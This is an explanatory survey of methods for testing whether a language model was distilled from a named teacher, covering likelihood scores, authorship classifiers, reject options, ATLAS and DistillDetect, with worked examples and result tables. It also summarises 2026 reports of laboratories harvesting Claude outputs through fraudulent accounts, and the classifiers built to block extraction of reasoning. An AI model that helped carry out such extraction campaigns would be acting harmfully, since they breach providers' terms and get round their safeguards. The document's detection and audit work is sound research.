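# Testing whether a language model was distilled from a named teacher

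## Distillation, candidate teachers and what an auditor can see

Model distillation means training one language model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Some also train on the output of a competitor's model, which the large commercial providers prohibit. A released model does not include a record of its training text, so an outsider who suspects a particular teacher has to look for other evidence.

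A distillation test looks for evidence of distillation in the student's behaviour. The auditor names a teacher, measures how closely the student agrees with it, and compares the result with a baseline, which is an estimate of how much agreement to expect without distillation. The measurement means little without a baseline because language models also resemble one another for other reasons. They train on overlapping collections of public text, and two competent models will often solve the same equation in the same way. The methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from and whether it lets the auditor assign a probability to the explanation that no distillation took place.

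### Training on a teacher's answers

Developers commonly distill language models by supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on prompts paired with the answers it should give. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The developer chooses a base student and a set of prompts, sends every prompt to the teacher, often inside a template of instructions, and trains the student on the prompts and the teacher's answers.

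The student then works through these pairs one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Given the prompt and the teacher's answer so far, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, to make the token the teacher actually produced more probable. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, only the tokens of the answer counted towards the training score.

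A model can be distilled without access to the teacher's weights. An account and a small budget for queries can be enough. Rawat and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with public weights, on roughly a thousand answers from OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The student's score on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 39.8 to 53.4 percent.

The reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, is often the most useful material for this purpose. Traces also make up most of the model's output. On one set of prompts, responses from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged 5,086 words with the trace and 284 without it.

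A student model is usually trained further after distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes later stages of fine-tuning on other data, preference optimisation (training on judgements of which answer is better) and reinforcement learning (training on rewards). A third party may carry out some of these stages. The auditor usually sees only the final model, and each later stage may have altered any traces of the teacher that distillation left.

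### Scoring a text by its likelihood

Many of the tests rest on the same quantity that fine-tuning pushes down, the average negative log-likelihood of a text. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y* of *L* tokens and a model *M*, it is

$$\ell_M(x,y) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the term inside the logarithm is the probability that *M* gives to the token at position *t*, once it has the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the answer. A lower value means that the model predicts the text better. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score zero.

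Suppose a teacher's answer has three tokens, and a student assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. After fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, the student assigns the same tokens 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the average falls to 0.34. To get these probabilities, the auditor feeds the teacher's text to the student and records how probable each token was. The student does not generate any text.

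Dividing by *L* lets the auditor compare long answers with short ones, but it also makes differences look smaller than they are. If two models differ by 0.05 per token over a 2,000-token answer, one gives the whole text a probability about e<sup>100</sup> times higher than the other does. That ratio compares two models' predictions of one text and is not the odds that the student was trained on the teacher. A low score may only mean that the text is easy to predict. Rawat and colleagues found that raw likelihood can favour whichever teacher writes the most predictable prose, whether or not the student trained on it.

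### The accusations of 2026

Much of the public interest in this question is due to the companies that sell access to the strongest models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of harvesting output from its Claude models. By Anthropic's count, the three generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

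Anthropic attributed the campaigns using its own records, which included IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases reports from other companies that had observed the same actors. The metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the firm's published product plans, and its accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic did not report any test of how the accused laboratories' models behave.

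Logs of this kind can show that someone collected a teacher's answers. Concluding that the collector then trained a particular model on them requires a further inference, which may be strong or weak depending on the circumstances. In a behavioural test, agreement between student and teacher might show that the student was trained on the teacher's text, but not who gathered it, since a developer can also use answers that others have collected and published. Behavioural tests may entirely miss some of the conduct that Anthropic described. For instance, DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student trained on such grades may never have seen any of Claude's writing to imitate.

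More developers have since been accused of distillation. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, a US government advisory of September 8 named six Chinese companies, and Anthropic has separately attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories based in China.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that its countermeasures had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent, based on what the company called early evidence. The figure refers to reasoning in particular. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

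*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language news report by 许, explains why Anthropic guards the traces. In Anthropic's evaluation, students trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, against 71.8 percent for students trained on summarised traces. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and deployed classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. That rate covers errors in judging requests to Claude and has no bearing on how often a test of a finished student would implicate the wrong developer.

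### Levels of access

An auditor outside the provider has less information, though the amount varies from case to case. In the most limited case, the auditor sees only text. They send probe prompts to the student and to the possible teachers and compare the replies, as any customer could. Jang and colleagues designed their method for this case, in which the auditor has no access to weights, token probabilities, training data or an earlier version of the student.

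With token probabilities, an auditor can do the likelihood calculation described above. Some commercial interfaces return them, and anyone who can run a model can compute them. The auditor needs the probabilities the student assigns to the teacher's answer, so an interface that reports them only for the student's own replies is not enough.

The usual labels for these levels of access are unreliable. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper on the statistical side of the problem, call access to next-token probabilities "grey-box" and access to generated text alone "black-box". Rawat and colleagues say their method needs only black-box access, yet they assume the auditor can read the student's logits, the raw scores used to calculate a model's probabilities. Even the measure that Chen and Du class as black-box requires more than ordinary chat access. It checks, at each position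 in the teacher's text, whether the student's most probable next token matches the teacher's, so the auditor must be able to make the student continue that text from any point.

An auditor who has a model's weights can compute token probabilities for any text and train further copies of the model for comparison. The weights do not reveal the training data. Running the models can also be expensive. Rawat and colleagues needed eight H200 processors, which are among the more expensive AI chips, to run DeepSeek-R1.

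An auditor who has the student's current weights may not have an earlier checkpoint, meaning a version of the student or a close relative from before the suspected distillation. The developer may have published one, as with QwQ-32B, whose preview version came out four months earlier. For GPT-OSS, Rawat and colleagues found no suitable candidate in the same family. A checkpoint can mislead if the developer saved it after the distillation had already taken place. Jang and colleagues stress this risk for models with a long chain of later training.

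The teacher's query logs are the rarest form of access and potentially the most valuable. Chen and Du assume that the teacher's owner has identified the suspect's queries and gives them to the auditor, who can then test the student on the prompts used to train it. They concede that this may be hard in practice. An auditor without logs has to use public prompts and hope that the teacher's influence extends beyond the questions used in the distillation.

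Testing also depends on access to the teacher. OpenAI's o1, for example, does not expose its original reasoning, so an outside auditor cannot collect the output that would be most informative about a student trained on it. Measures like Anthropic's that hide reasoning from distillers also hide it from independent auditors. The teacher's owner is therefore often the party best equipped to run a test, but it is also the accuser.

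Distillation tests differ from tests of weight ancestry, which ask whether one model's parameters derive from another's through fine-tuning or compression. The two kinds of test can give different results for the same model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, takes its weights from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another company's model, and its training answers from DeepSeek-R1. Watermarking plants a detectable statistical pattern in the teacher's text, and a student trained on that text may pick up the pattern. It doesn't work on text collected before the provider switched it on, and Rawat and colleagues cite work in which later training weakened or removed the watermark.

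### Candidate teachers and the word "reference"

An auditor who suspects one named teacher will usually compare it with others, and the full list is called the candidate pool. Closed-set classifiers must choose a teacher from this pool, even if the true teacher is not in it. Other methods can abstain. Jang and colleagues take an abstention to mean only that the current evidence supports no candidate, since a candidate could still have supplied text at some earlier stage. The choice of pool also limits how fine a distinction any method can draw, because successive releases of one model, or a model and another distilled from it, may write too similarly for a test to separate them.

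Rawat and colleagues use "reference model" to mean the student's earlier checkpoint, though a newcomer might take it to mean the named teacher. Their method measures how much better the student predicts a teacher's text than that checkpoint does. They also allow a base model, an older generation of the same family or a smaller variant to serve as the reference model. "Earlier checkpoint" is the safer name, because readers can't mistake it for the teacher.

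Other papers use "reference" for a group of models that shows how much agreement is ordinary. Jang and colleagues use "reference-population normalization" to mean judging the distance between student and candidate against the distances among the candidates. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, reverses the usual direction of scoring. The teacher scores the student's output, and a set of "independent reference models" guards against the possibility that the output is simply easy for most models. "Comparison models" is an unambiguous name for such a set when its members are outside the candidate pool. Chen and Du use "reference answers" for the solutions supplied with a set of questions, and they train the comparison models that never see the teacher's text on those solutions.

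## Choosing among listed teachers: similarity scores and classifiers

The simplest way to use a candidate pool of *K* known systems is to score how closely the student resembles each one and name the system with the highest score. Researchers call this a closed-set task. Auditors can attempt it without an earlier checkpoint and without knowing how much resemblance is ordinary, because they compare the candidates only with one another.

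Much of the closed-set literature is about identifying which model wrote a given text. A classifier learns from labelled samples of each system's writing and then assigns new text to one of those systems. To test for distillation, the auditor runs the classifier on the student's text. The student isn't one of the listed systems, so the test assumes that it writes more like its teacher than like any other candidate.

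### Word similarity and part-of-speech patterns

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of this kind on language models. The students were copies of GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, trained on the outputs of five larger models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma2-9B. The tasks were summarising, answering short reasoning questions and following general instructions. For the reasoning questions, each teacher gave its reasoning as well as the answer.

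They first measured similarity directly, both by comparing word counts and with BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's internal representations. Neither measure reliably identified the teacher. For instance, when Llama3-8B was the true teacher, the student's answers to one set of science questions were slightly closer to Llama3-70B's on both measures. A classifier that used similarity alone had an average AUC of about 0.52. AUC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct pairing above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

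Perplexity, a rescaled form of the average negative log-likelihood, was no more dependable. Each candidate teacher scored the student's text, on the assumption that the true teacher would assign it low perplexity. But Gemma2-9B assigned much higher perplexity to film-review summaries from its own student.

Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues tagged each word with its part of speech and took the 50 most common four-tag patterns in the teachers' writing. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight, to predict the teacher from the patterns in a text. They tested it on the students' outputs, where guessing would score 0.2, and did the same with two other classifiers, one that used sequences of up to four words and one built on the language model BERT.

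| Dataset | Part-of-speech patterns | Word sequences | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| PubMed (summaries of scientific papers) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (summaries of film reviews) | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| CommonsenseQA (questions) | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| OpenbookQA (questions) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| QuaRel (questions) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
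| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

These figures come from the paper's results table, and its text gives slightly different ones for some datasets. Part-of-speech patterns did best on six of the seven datasets, though they beat word sequences by only two or three points on news and PubMed summaries.

Word sequences worked fairly well in a classifier even though overall word similarity was nearly useless, probably because the prompt determines most of the words in an answer. A similarity score counts all the words, while a classifier can learn to rely on the few that differ between teachers.

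At an accuracy of 0.71, the classifier attributed nearly three in ten outputs to the wrong teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues call the practical implications unclear. The conditions were also favourable, since each student learned one task from one teacher and had no later training. According to the study, further fine-tuning, several teachers for one student and teachers that share training data could obscure the signal.

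### How much of a teacher's style a student keeps

Classifiers do much better at identifying which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one to tell five commercial chat systems apart with 97.1 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was still 88.9 percent after they removed the punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words.

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, once on answers from Llama3.1-8B and once on answers from Gemma2-9B. A classifier told the two resulting models apart with 98.9 percent accuracy. When they fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where guessing gives 50. Fine-tuning on another model's answers evidently passes on much of that model's style, and it can hide much of the difference between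 base models.

The student still differs from its teacher, however. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers to distinguish distilled students from their own teachers, a task where guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. With all features combined, accuracy was 74.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and its student Minitron-4B, 77.9 percent for Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-2-2B, and 99.6 percent for Mistral-NeMo-12B and its Minitron-8B student. For the Mistral pair, accuracy was still 88.2 percent after another model had paraphrased every response in full.

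This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' findings, because a student can be closer to its teacher than to any other candidate and still be easy to distinguish from it. But it means that a classifier's accuracy at identifying authors is a poor predictor of its accuracy at identifying teachers, because it may have learned to recognise exactly those habits that a student fails to pick up.

Accuracy also depends on the probe prompts, because tasks that fix the content leave little room for a model's habits to show. In an eight-way test, Modarres and colleagues identified the author of 95.3 percent of responses that gave arguments or advice, but only 35.9 percent of rewritten passages and 39.4 percent of texts synthesised from supplied notes.

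Another experiment removed the prompt's contribution by representing each response as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and subtracting the average embedding of all eight models' responses to the same prompt. On a held-out set of prompts that included those tasks, accuracy with embeddings rose from 50.5 to 74.9 percent. This supports the idea that content shared by all the candidates was hiding the differences between them. The correction only works if the auditor has every candidate's answer to every prompt.

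### Matching image models to their teachers

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem in image models. The auditor is assumed to have the student's weights and be able to query each candidate teacher, but has none of the training data and so must make up the inputs. For image classifiers, the method trains a generator to produce images that the student labels confidently and that reproduce the activation statistics stored in the student's layers. For text-to-image models, the input is an empty prompt.

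The method then compares the outputs of student and teacher. One kind of score works input by input. If *g* is the student, *f* a candidate teacher and δ a measure of the distance between two outputs, the score over *N* inputs is

$$S_{\text{point}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\delta\big(g(x_n),f(x_n)\big)+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Near-perfect agreement counts heavily. A distance of 0.01 contributes about 100 to the sum and a distance of 1 contributes about 1, so a few inputs on which the models coincide can decide the result. The other kind of score compares the two sets of outputs as wholes. For classifiers it first rotates the teacher's outputs to line up with the student's as well as possible, which can reveal a shared structure that single comparisons miss. With either score, the method names the teacher that scores highest.

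With 100 synthetic images, the input-by-input score identified the right teacher among four candidates for 87 percent of students on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On ImageNet, with three candidates, it was right for 75 percent. For ten published text-to-image students, it made no errors with 50 or more inputs. The empty prompt was an especially good probe for these students because, according to Shi and colleagues, it had been used to distill them.

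Shi and colleagues define their task as determining whether a student was distilled from "a given teacher", which is the question an auditor with a named teacher needs to answer. In most of their experiments, however, they pick the teacher from a list, partly because this avoids calibrating a threshold. In one experiment they test each teacher separately, pairing each of the ten text-to-image students with its true teacher and with the two wrong ones. They declared distillation whenever a test of statistical independence gave a p-value below 0.05. Accuracy was 0.74 with 10 inputs, 0.86 with 50 and 0.80 with 100. Always answering "no" would score 0.67, since twenty of the thirty pairs had the wrong teacher.

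False detections seem to have increased with the number of inputs. The paper also reports F1, a measure that combines missed detections with false ones. Together, the average accuracy and F1 imply roughly one false detection among the twenty wrong pairs with 10 inputs, three with 50 and five with 100. Such an increase would be expected if the outputs of two unrelated image generators are never quite independent, and it suggests that independence is the wrong null hypothesis for a test of distillation.

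Shi and colleagues also varied how much weight training gave to matching the teacher rather than the correct labels. When matching the teacher had less than half the weight, the student could be at least as far from its teacher as from an independently trained model of the same architecture. They say their rule fails in such cases.

### Why a forced choice misleads

A closed-set method can give a confident answer when the true source isn't on the list. Suppose an auditor has a text of 200 tokens and three listed systems, A, B and C. The average negative log-likelihood of the text is 3.000 per token under B and C, and 2.977 under A. All three predict it badly, with probabilities of around e<sup>-600</sup>. But A's advantage of 0.023 per token adds up to 4.6 over the whole text, which makes the text about 100 times more probable under A than under either of the others. If the auditor had no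 reason to prefer one system beforehand, the probability of system *k* given the text *y* is

$$P(k \mid y) = \frac{p_k(y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j(y)}$$

For A this comes to 100 / (100 + 1 + 1), or about 98 percent.

Now suppose that the text came from a fourth system, D, under which it averages 1.5 per token. If the auditor adds D to the list, A's share falls from 98 percent to about e<sup>-295</sup>, which is effectively zero. The 98 percent was correct only on the assumption that the source was A, B or C. The formula depends only on the ratios between candidates, so it doesn't show whether any of them fits the text well. If D is left off the list, a longer text would make the auditor even more confident that the source is A.

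Something similar happens with real models. Sun and colleagues left one system at a time off their classifier's list. With Grok missing, the classifier assigned 82.8 percent of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. It also assigned most of Claude's and Gemini's responses to ChatGPT when those systems were missing. The percentage for Grok can't establish whether Grok learned from ChatGPT's text, because the classifier had to assign every response to a system on its list.

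A match also doesn't show which model learned from the other. When ChatGPT was not among the options, the classifier assigned 55.9 percent of ChatGPT's responses to Phi-4, a model with public weights whose developers trained it on a substantial amount of synthetic text. If either model learned from the other, Phi-4 is more likely to be the student.

### Classifiers that can reject

One option is to let the classifier reject an input instead of naming a teacher. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on such classifiers back to 1970 and distinguishes two reasons for rejecting. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs that fit several classes about equally well. Novelty rejection is for inputs unlike anything in the training data, so it is the kind needed when the true teacher isn't on the list.

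*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the common rule of accepting an answer only if the highest class probability exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces errors among the accepted answers but increases rejections. The rule handles ambiguity well, but in the example above, A's 98 percent would pass a threshold of 95 percent because the auditor calculated it with a formula that discards the poor fit. Trained classifiers often give lower confidence to unfamiliar inputs, so the rule also has some value against novelty, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

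Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, ran such an experiment on book-length texts by ten language models. They held out one model at a time and let each classifier reject a text when its confidence fell below a threshold. With plentiful training text, four supervised classifiers had F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96 on books by known models, but 0.28 to 0.49 on books by the held-out model, which they should have rejected. The best version of Shetty and colleagues' own method reached 0.58 on the held-out model's books. Two versions of that method rejected human authors perfectly, so the difficulty was in telling an unfamiliar model from the known ones.

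Classifiers have the most trouble rejecting unlisted systems that are closely related to a listed one. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports tests of a classifier that was trained on 17 image generators and had to reject images from ten others. With a threshold that kept 95 percent of images from known generators, fine-tuned variants of a listed family were the hardest to reject. The classifier mostly failed to reject Midjourney 6 when Midjourney 7 was on the list, and it also confidently assigned DALL·E 3 and Grok-2 to listed generators.

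An auditor most needs the reject option to work when the real source is an unlisted model closely related to the named teacher. If the named teacher was not the source, the real one may well be a sibling release or another model that learned from the same teacher.

### ATLAS and its rejection rates

A method can instead reject a text because no candidate explains it well in absolute terms. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built this into ATLAS, an authorship method that they also apply to distillation. (Jang and colleagues' method, SCOUT, abstains on different grounds, by comparing the leading candidate with the rest of the pool.)

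ATLAS starts from a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and keeps its weights frozen. For each candidate family, it trains a small set of extra weights on that family's writing, so that the adapted model predicts such writing better. The auditor can then compare how well each family's adapted model predicts a text. ATLAS correctly attributed 99.7 percent of texts from model versions in its training data. Its accuracy fell to 84.3 percent for later versions of the same families, and to 74.3 percent when the subject matter was also new.

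To look for teachers, Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on text from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. For a text *y*, let *s<sub>k</sub>*(*y*) be the average log-likelihood per token under the model adapted to family *k*, and *s*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) the same quantity under the frozen model. They calculate

$$\tilde{s}_k(y) = s_k(y) - s_0(y), \qquad z_k(y) = \frac{\tilde{s}_k(y)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

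The first expression is the improvement from adapting to family *k*. The second compares it with the mean μ<sub>k</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>k</sub> of the same improvement on 3,994 texts from Mistral and Llama models, which are outside the three families. ATLAS assigns the text to the family with the highest *z*.

Standardisation can change which teacher is chosen. Suppose a text gains 0.12 per token from adapting to Claude and 0.10 from adapting to GPT. If the typical gain on unrelated text is 0.10 for the Claude version and 0.06 for the GPT version, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for both, the standardised scores are 1 for Claude and 2 for GPT, so the text is attributed to GPT.

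ATLAS rejects a text if none of the three adaptations improves on the frozen model (every *s̃<sub>k</sub>* is negative). Ko and colleagues tested six published students whose makers name the teacher, seven recent models with no reported teacher, and two comparison models with no reported distillation from the three families. For the distilled students, they collected one text for each of 1,997 prompts and scored only the final answers, not any reasoning traces. The table gives the percentage of each model's texts that ATLAS rejected and the percentage it assigned to each family.

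| Model | Rejected | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Students, with their stated teacher* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B (GPT) | 10.6 | 93.6 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (GPT) | 30.2 | 87.3 | 11.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Claude) | 1.8 | 5.8 | 92.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Claude) | 8.0 | 23.0 | 76.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Gemini) | 0.6 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (Gemini) | 1.5 | 30.6 | 6.1 | 63.3 |
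| *Deployed models, no reported teacher* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.1 | 90.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.4 | 41.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 84.7 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.2 | 31.5 | 63.6 | 4.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.2 | 56.4 | 43.6 | 0.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo | 0.1 | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.1 | 14.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| *Comparison models* | | | | |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 68.2 | 40.6 | 23.2 | 36.2 |
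| Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct | 74.6 | 37.7 | 18.7 | 43.7 |

ATLAS assigned all six students to the right family. The two built on Qwen3-8B are the most persuasive, because ATLAS separated the one taught by GPT from the one taught by Gemini even though they share a base model. But six students are a small sample. If they are treated as independent trials, the result is compatible at the 95 percent level with a true success rate as low as about 61 percent. All six teachers came from families on the list, so the results don't show how ATLAS would classify a model whose teacher came from an unlisted family.

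ATLAS rejected most texts from the two comparison models and almost none from the seven deployed ones. Five more deployed models, including Grok-4.7, had rejection rates between 0.2 and 1.5 percent. Ko and colleagues describe these results only as resemblance, and don't conclude that the deployed models all learned from GPT, Claude or Gemini.

A low rejection rate means that adapting Qwen2.5-7B to at least one of the three families made it better at predicting nearly all of the model's texts. This is a weak condition because any improvement over the frozen model is enough, even one no larger than unrelated models typically show. In the example above, if the Claude version gained 0.05 on a text and the GPT version gained 0.01, both gains would be below average for unrelated text, but ATLAS would still accept it.

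The rates don't follow known distillation very closely either. ATLAS rejected 30.2 percent of texts from a Llama model that had learned from GPT-5, far more than from any of the deployed models. It rejected only 0.4 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's texts, yet these were divided among the three families much like the texts of the two comparison models. If one teacher had shaped DeepSeek-V3.2's style, we would expect one family to stand out more clearly. A better explanation may be that recent assistants write in similar ways, and that adapting an older model to any of them helps it predict the others. The two comparison models are small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their results do little to rule this out.

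The family shares for deployed models also need careful interpretation. When Ko and colleagues tested an earlier, five-family version of ATLAS on later releases, it assigned most of the texts it misclassified to Claude. When the subject matter was also new, it assigned 52.5 percent of Gemini texts and 24.2 percent of GPT texts to Claude. That version used a different scoring rule, so the bias may not carry over in full, but it could explain some of the Claude resemblance in GLM, MiniMax and Kimi. A stronger control would be a recent, capable model whose developer could document that it had never been trained on text from the three families. For the Qwen3-8B students, an easier control would be to run ATLAS on Qwen3-8B before distillation and see how it divides the model's texts among the families.

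## Comparing the student with its own earlier checkpoint

DistillDetect, the method of Rawat and colleagues, ranks candidate teachers by how much the student has improved at predicting their text since a checkpoint from before the suspected distillation. A teacher therefore gains no advantage from text that was already easy for the student to predict.

### The reference-normalised score

The auditor starts with a set of public questions, which Rawat and colleagues call proxy prompts because they stand in for the developer's unknown training prompts. The auditor sends each prompt to every candidate teacher and keeps the answers, including any reasoning trace the teacher reveals. Both the student and the earlier checkpoint then process each answer, and the auditor records the average negative log-likelihood per token, or loss, under each model. For teacher *k*'s answer *y<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*k*)</sup>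 to prompt *x<sub>i</sub>*, the reference-normalised score is

$$f_k(x_i) = \ell_R\big(x_i,y_i^{(k)}\big) - \ell_S\big(x_i,y_i^{(k)}\big)$$

where *S* is the student and *R* is the earlier checkpoint. A positive score means that the student predicts the answer better than the checkpoint did.

Suppose an auditor is comparing two teachers and finds these losses:

| | Loss under the checkpoint | Loss under the student | Score |
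|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Teacher B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The normalised score points to A, because each token of A's text became about 28 percent more probable on a geometric average (e<sup>0.25</sup> ≈ 1.28), compared with 11 percent for B's. Raw likelihood points to B, because the student's loss is lower on B's text, but that text is easy and the checkpoint already predicted it well.

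B's score is also positive, even if the student never saw any of B's text. This is expected if both teachers write worked solutions to mathematics problems, since practice on one teacher's solutions should help with the other's. A positive score alone is therefore weak evidence, and the method relies on the difference between the candidates' scores.

The auditor needs token probabilities from the student and its earlier checkpoint, but only text from the candidate teachers. Rawat and colleagues included o1, o3 and three Claude models among their candidates, which they could query only through commercial interfaces.

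The calculation also takes little compute, because the auditor doesn't have to train anything. With 200 prompts and ten candidates, there are 2,000 answers, and each goes through the student once and the checkpoint once. The two models should divide text into the same tokens, as models from one family usually do. Otherwise the two averages are in different units and their difference is hard to interpret.

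### Difficulty calibration

The score comes from research on membership inference, the task of determining whether a model's training data included a particular example. A simple approach is to guess that it did whenever the model's loss on the example is low. This produces many false positives, because some examples are easy for any competent model. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed correcting for this by subtracting the score that typical models would give the same example:

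$$s^{\text{cal}}(h,z) = s(h,z) - \mathbb{E}_g\big[s(g,z)\big]$$

Here *h* is the model under investigation, *z* is the example, and *s* is any score that tends to be higher for training examples. The models *g* are trained on other data from the same source. If *z* is easy, both terms are high and the difference is small. When *s* is the negative loss and *g* is the only comparison model, the formula becomes ℓ<sub>*g*</sub>(*z*) − ℓ<sub>*h*</sub>(*z*), which has the same form as DistillDetect's score.

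Watson and colleagues tested the correction on images and tabular records. It raised the AUC of the loss-based score in eight of nine comparisons, for example from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10. The improvement was most useful at strict thresholds, which allow few false positives. At such thresholds on CIFAR-10, the uncorrected score did little better than guessing, while the corrected score could still identify some training examples with high precision. Strict thresholds also matter in distillation tests, where a false positive may be a false accusation.

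Unlike this method, which trains new models on similar data for comparison, DistillDetect compares the student with an earlier version of itself. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) does the same for membership inference, comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it started from. The reasoning is that the difference between the two models' probabilities directly measures what fine-tuning changed.

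In DistillDetect, the student usually hasn't seen the probe answers, because the auditor's prompts differ from the developer's. A high score therefore suggests that the student has become better at predicting the teacher's writing in general, whether or not it memorised any particular answer.

DistillDetect also shares the weaknesses of difficulty calibration. According to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), some methods use tens or hundreds of comparison models, and calibration becomes harder with fewer. DistillDetect uses only one, so the auditor can't see how much the scores would change with another equally reasonable comparison model.

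*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) reports another problem with subtraction, which substantially raises the scores of some harder examples that were never in the training data. Something similar could happen with teachers. Suppose a third candidate, C, writes long and unusual solutions, and the student's loss on them falls from 1.60 to 1.30 only because it has trained on more long solutions in general. C would then score 0.30, higher than A's 0.25. The checkpoint shows how difficult each teacher's text was to begin with, but not how much the student would have improved on it after training on something else.

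### Ranking the teachers

Each candidate now has one score per prompt, and Rawat and colleagues use two rules to turn these into a choice. The mean rule picks the teacher with the highest average score. The sorted rule arranges each teacher's scores from highest to lowest, compares the teachers' highest scores with one another, then their second-highest scores, and so on. It picks the teacher that wins the largest share of these comparisons. If *f*<sub>*j*,(*r*)</sub> is teacher *j*'s *r*-th highest score, teacher *k*'s share over *N* prompts is

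$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[k=\arg\max_j f_{j,(r)}\Big]$$

The rules can disagree. If A scores 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 on three prompts and B scores 0.90, 0.12 and 0.08, B has the higher mean because of its 0.90, but A wins two of the three sorted comparisons, so the sorted rule picks A. Scores at the same rank may come from different prompts, so winning 98 percent of these comparisons doesn't mean scoring highest on 98 percent of prompts.

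The paper's main accuracy figure, labelled "Agg.", is the accuracy of whichever rule did better. Jang and colleagues, who used the evaluation code released with DistillDetect, describe it as counting a model as correct if either rule names the true teacher. The figure is generous because an auditor who doesn't already know the teacher can't tell which rule to believe when the rules disagree. The paper also reports the true teacher's average share of sorted comparisons, so readers can check whether the choice of rule affected a particular result.

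### Nineteen students with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues tested the method on students they distilled themselves. They combined four base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with three teachers (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B) and two sets of prompts. The prompts came from OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of mathematics problems, and from s1, a smaller set of difficult reasoning questions. Each student trained on about 1,000 answers. Of the 24 students, they kept the 19 that had improved on their base model.

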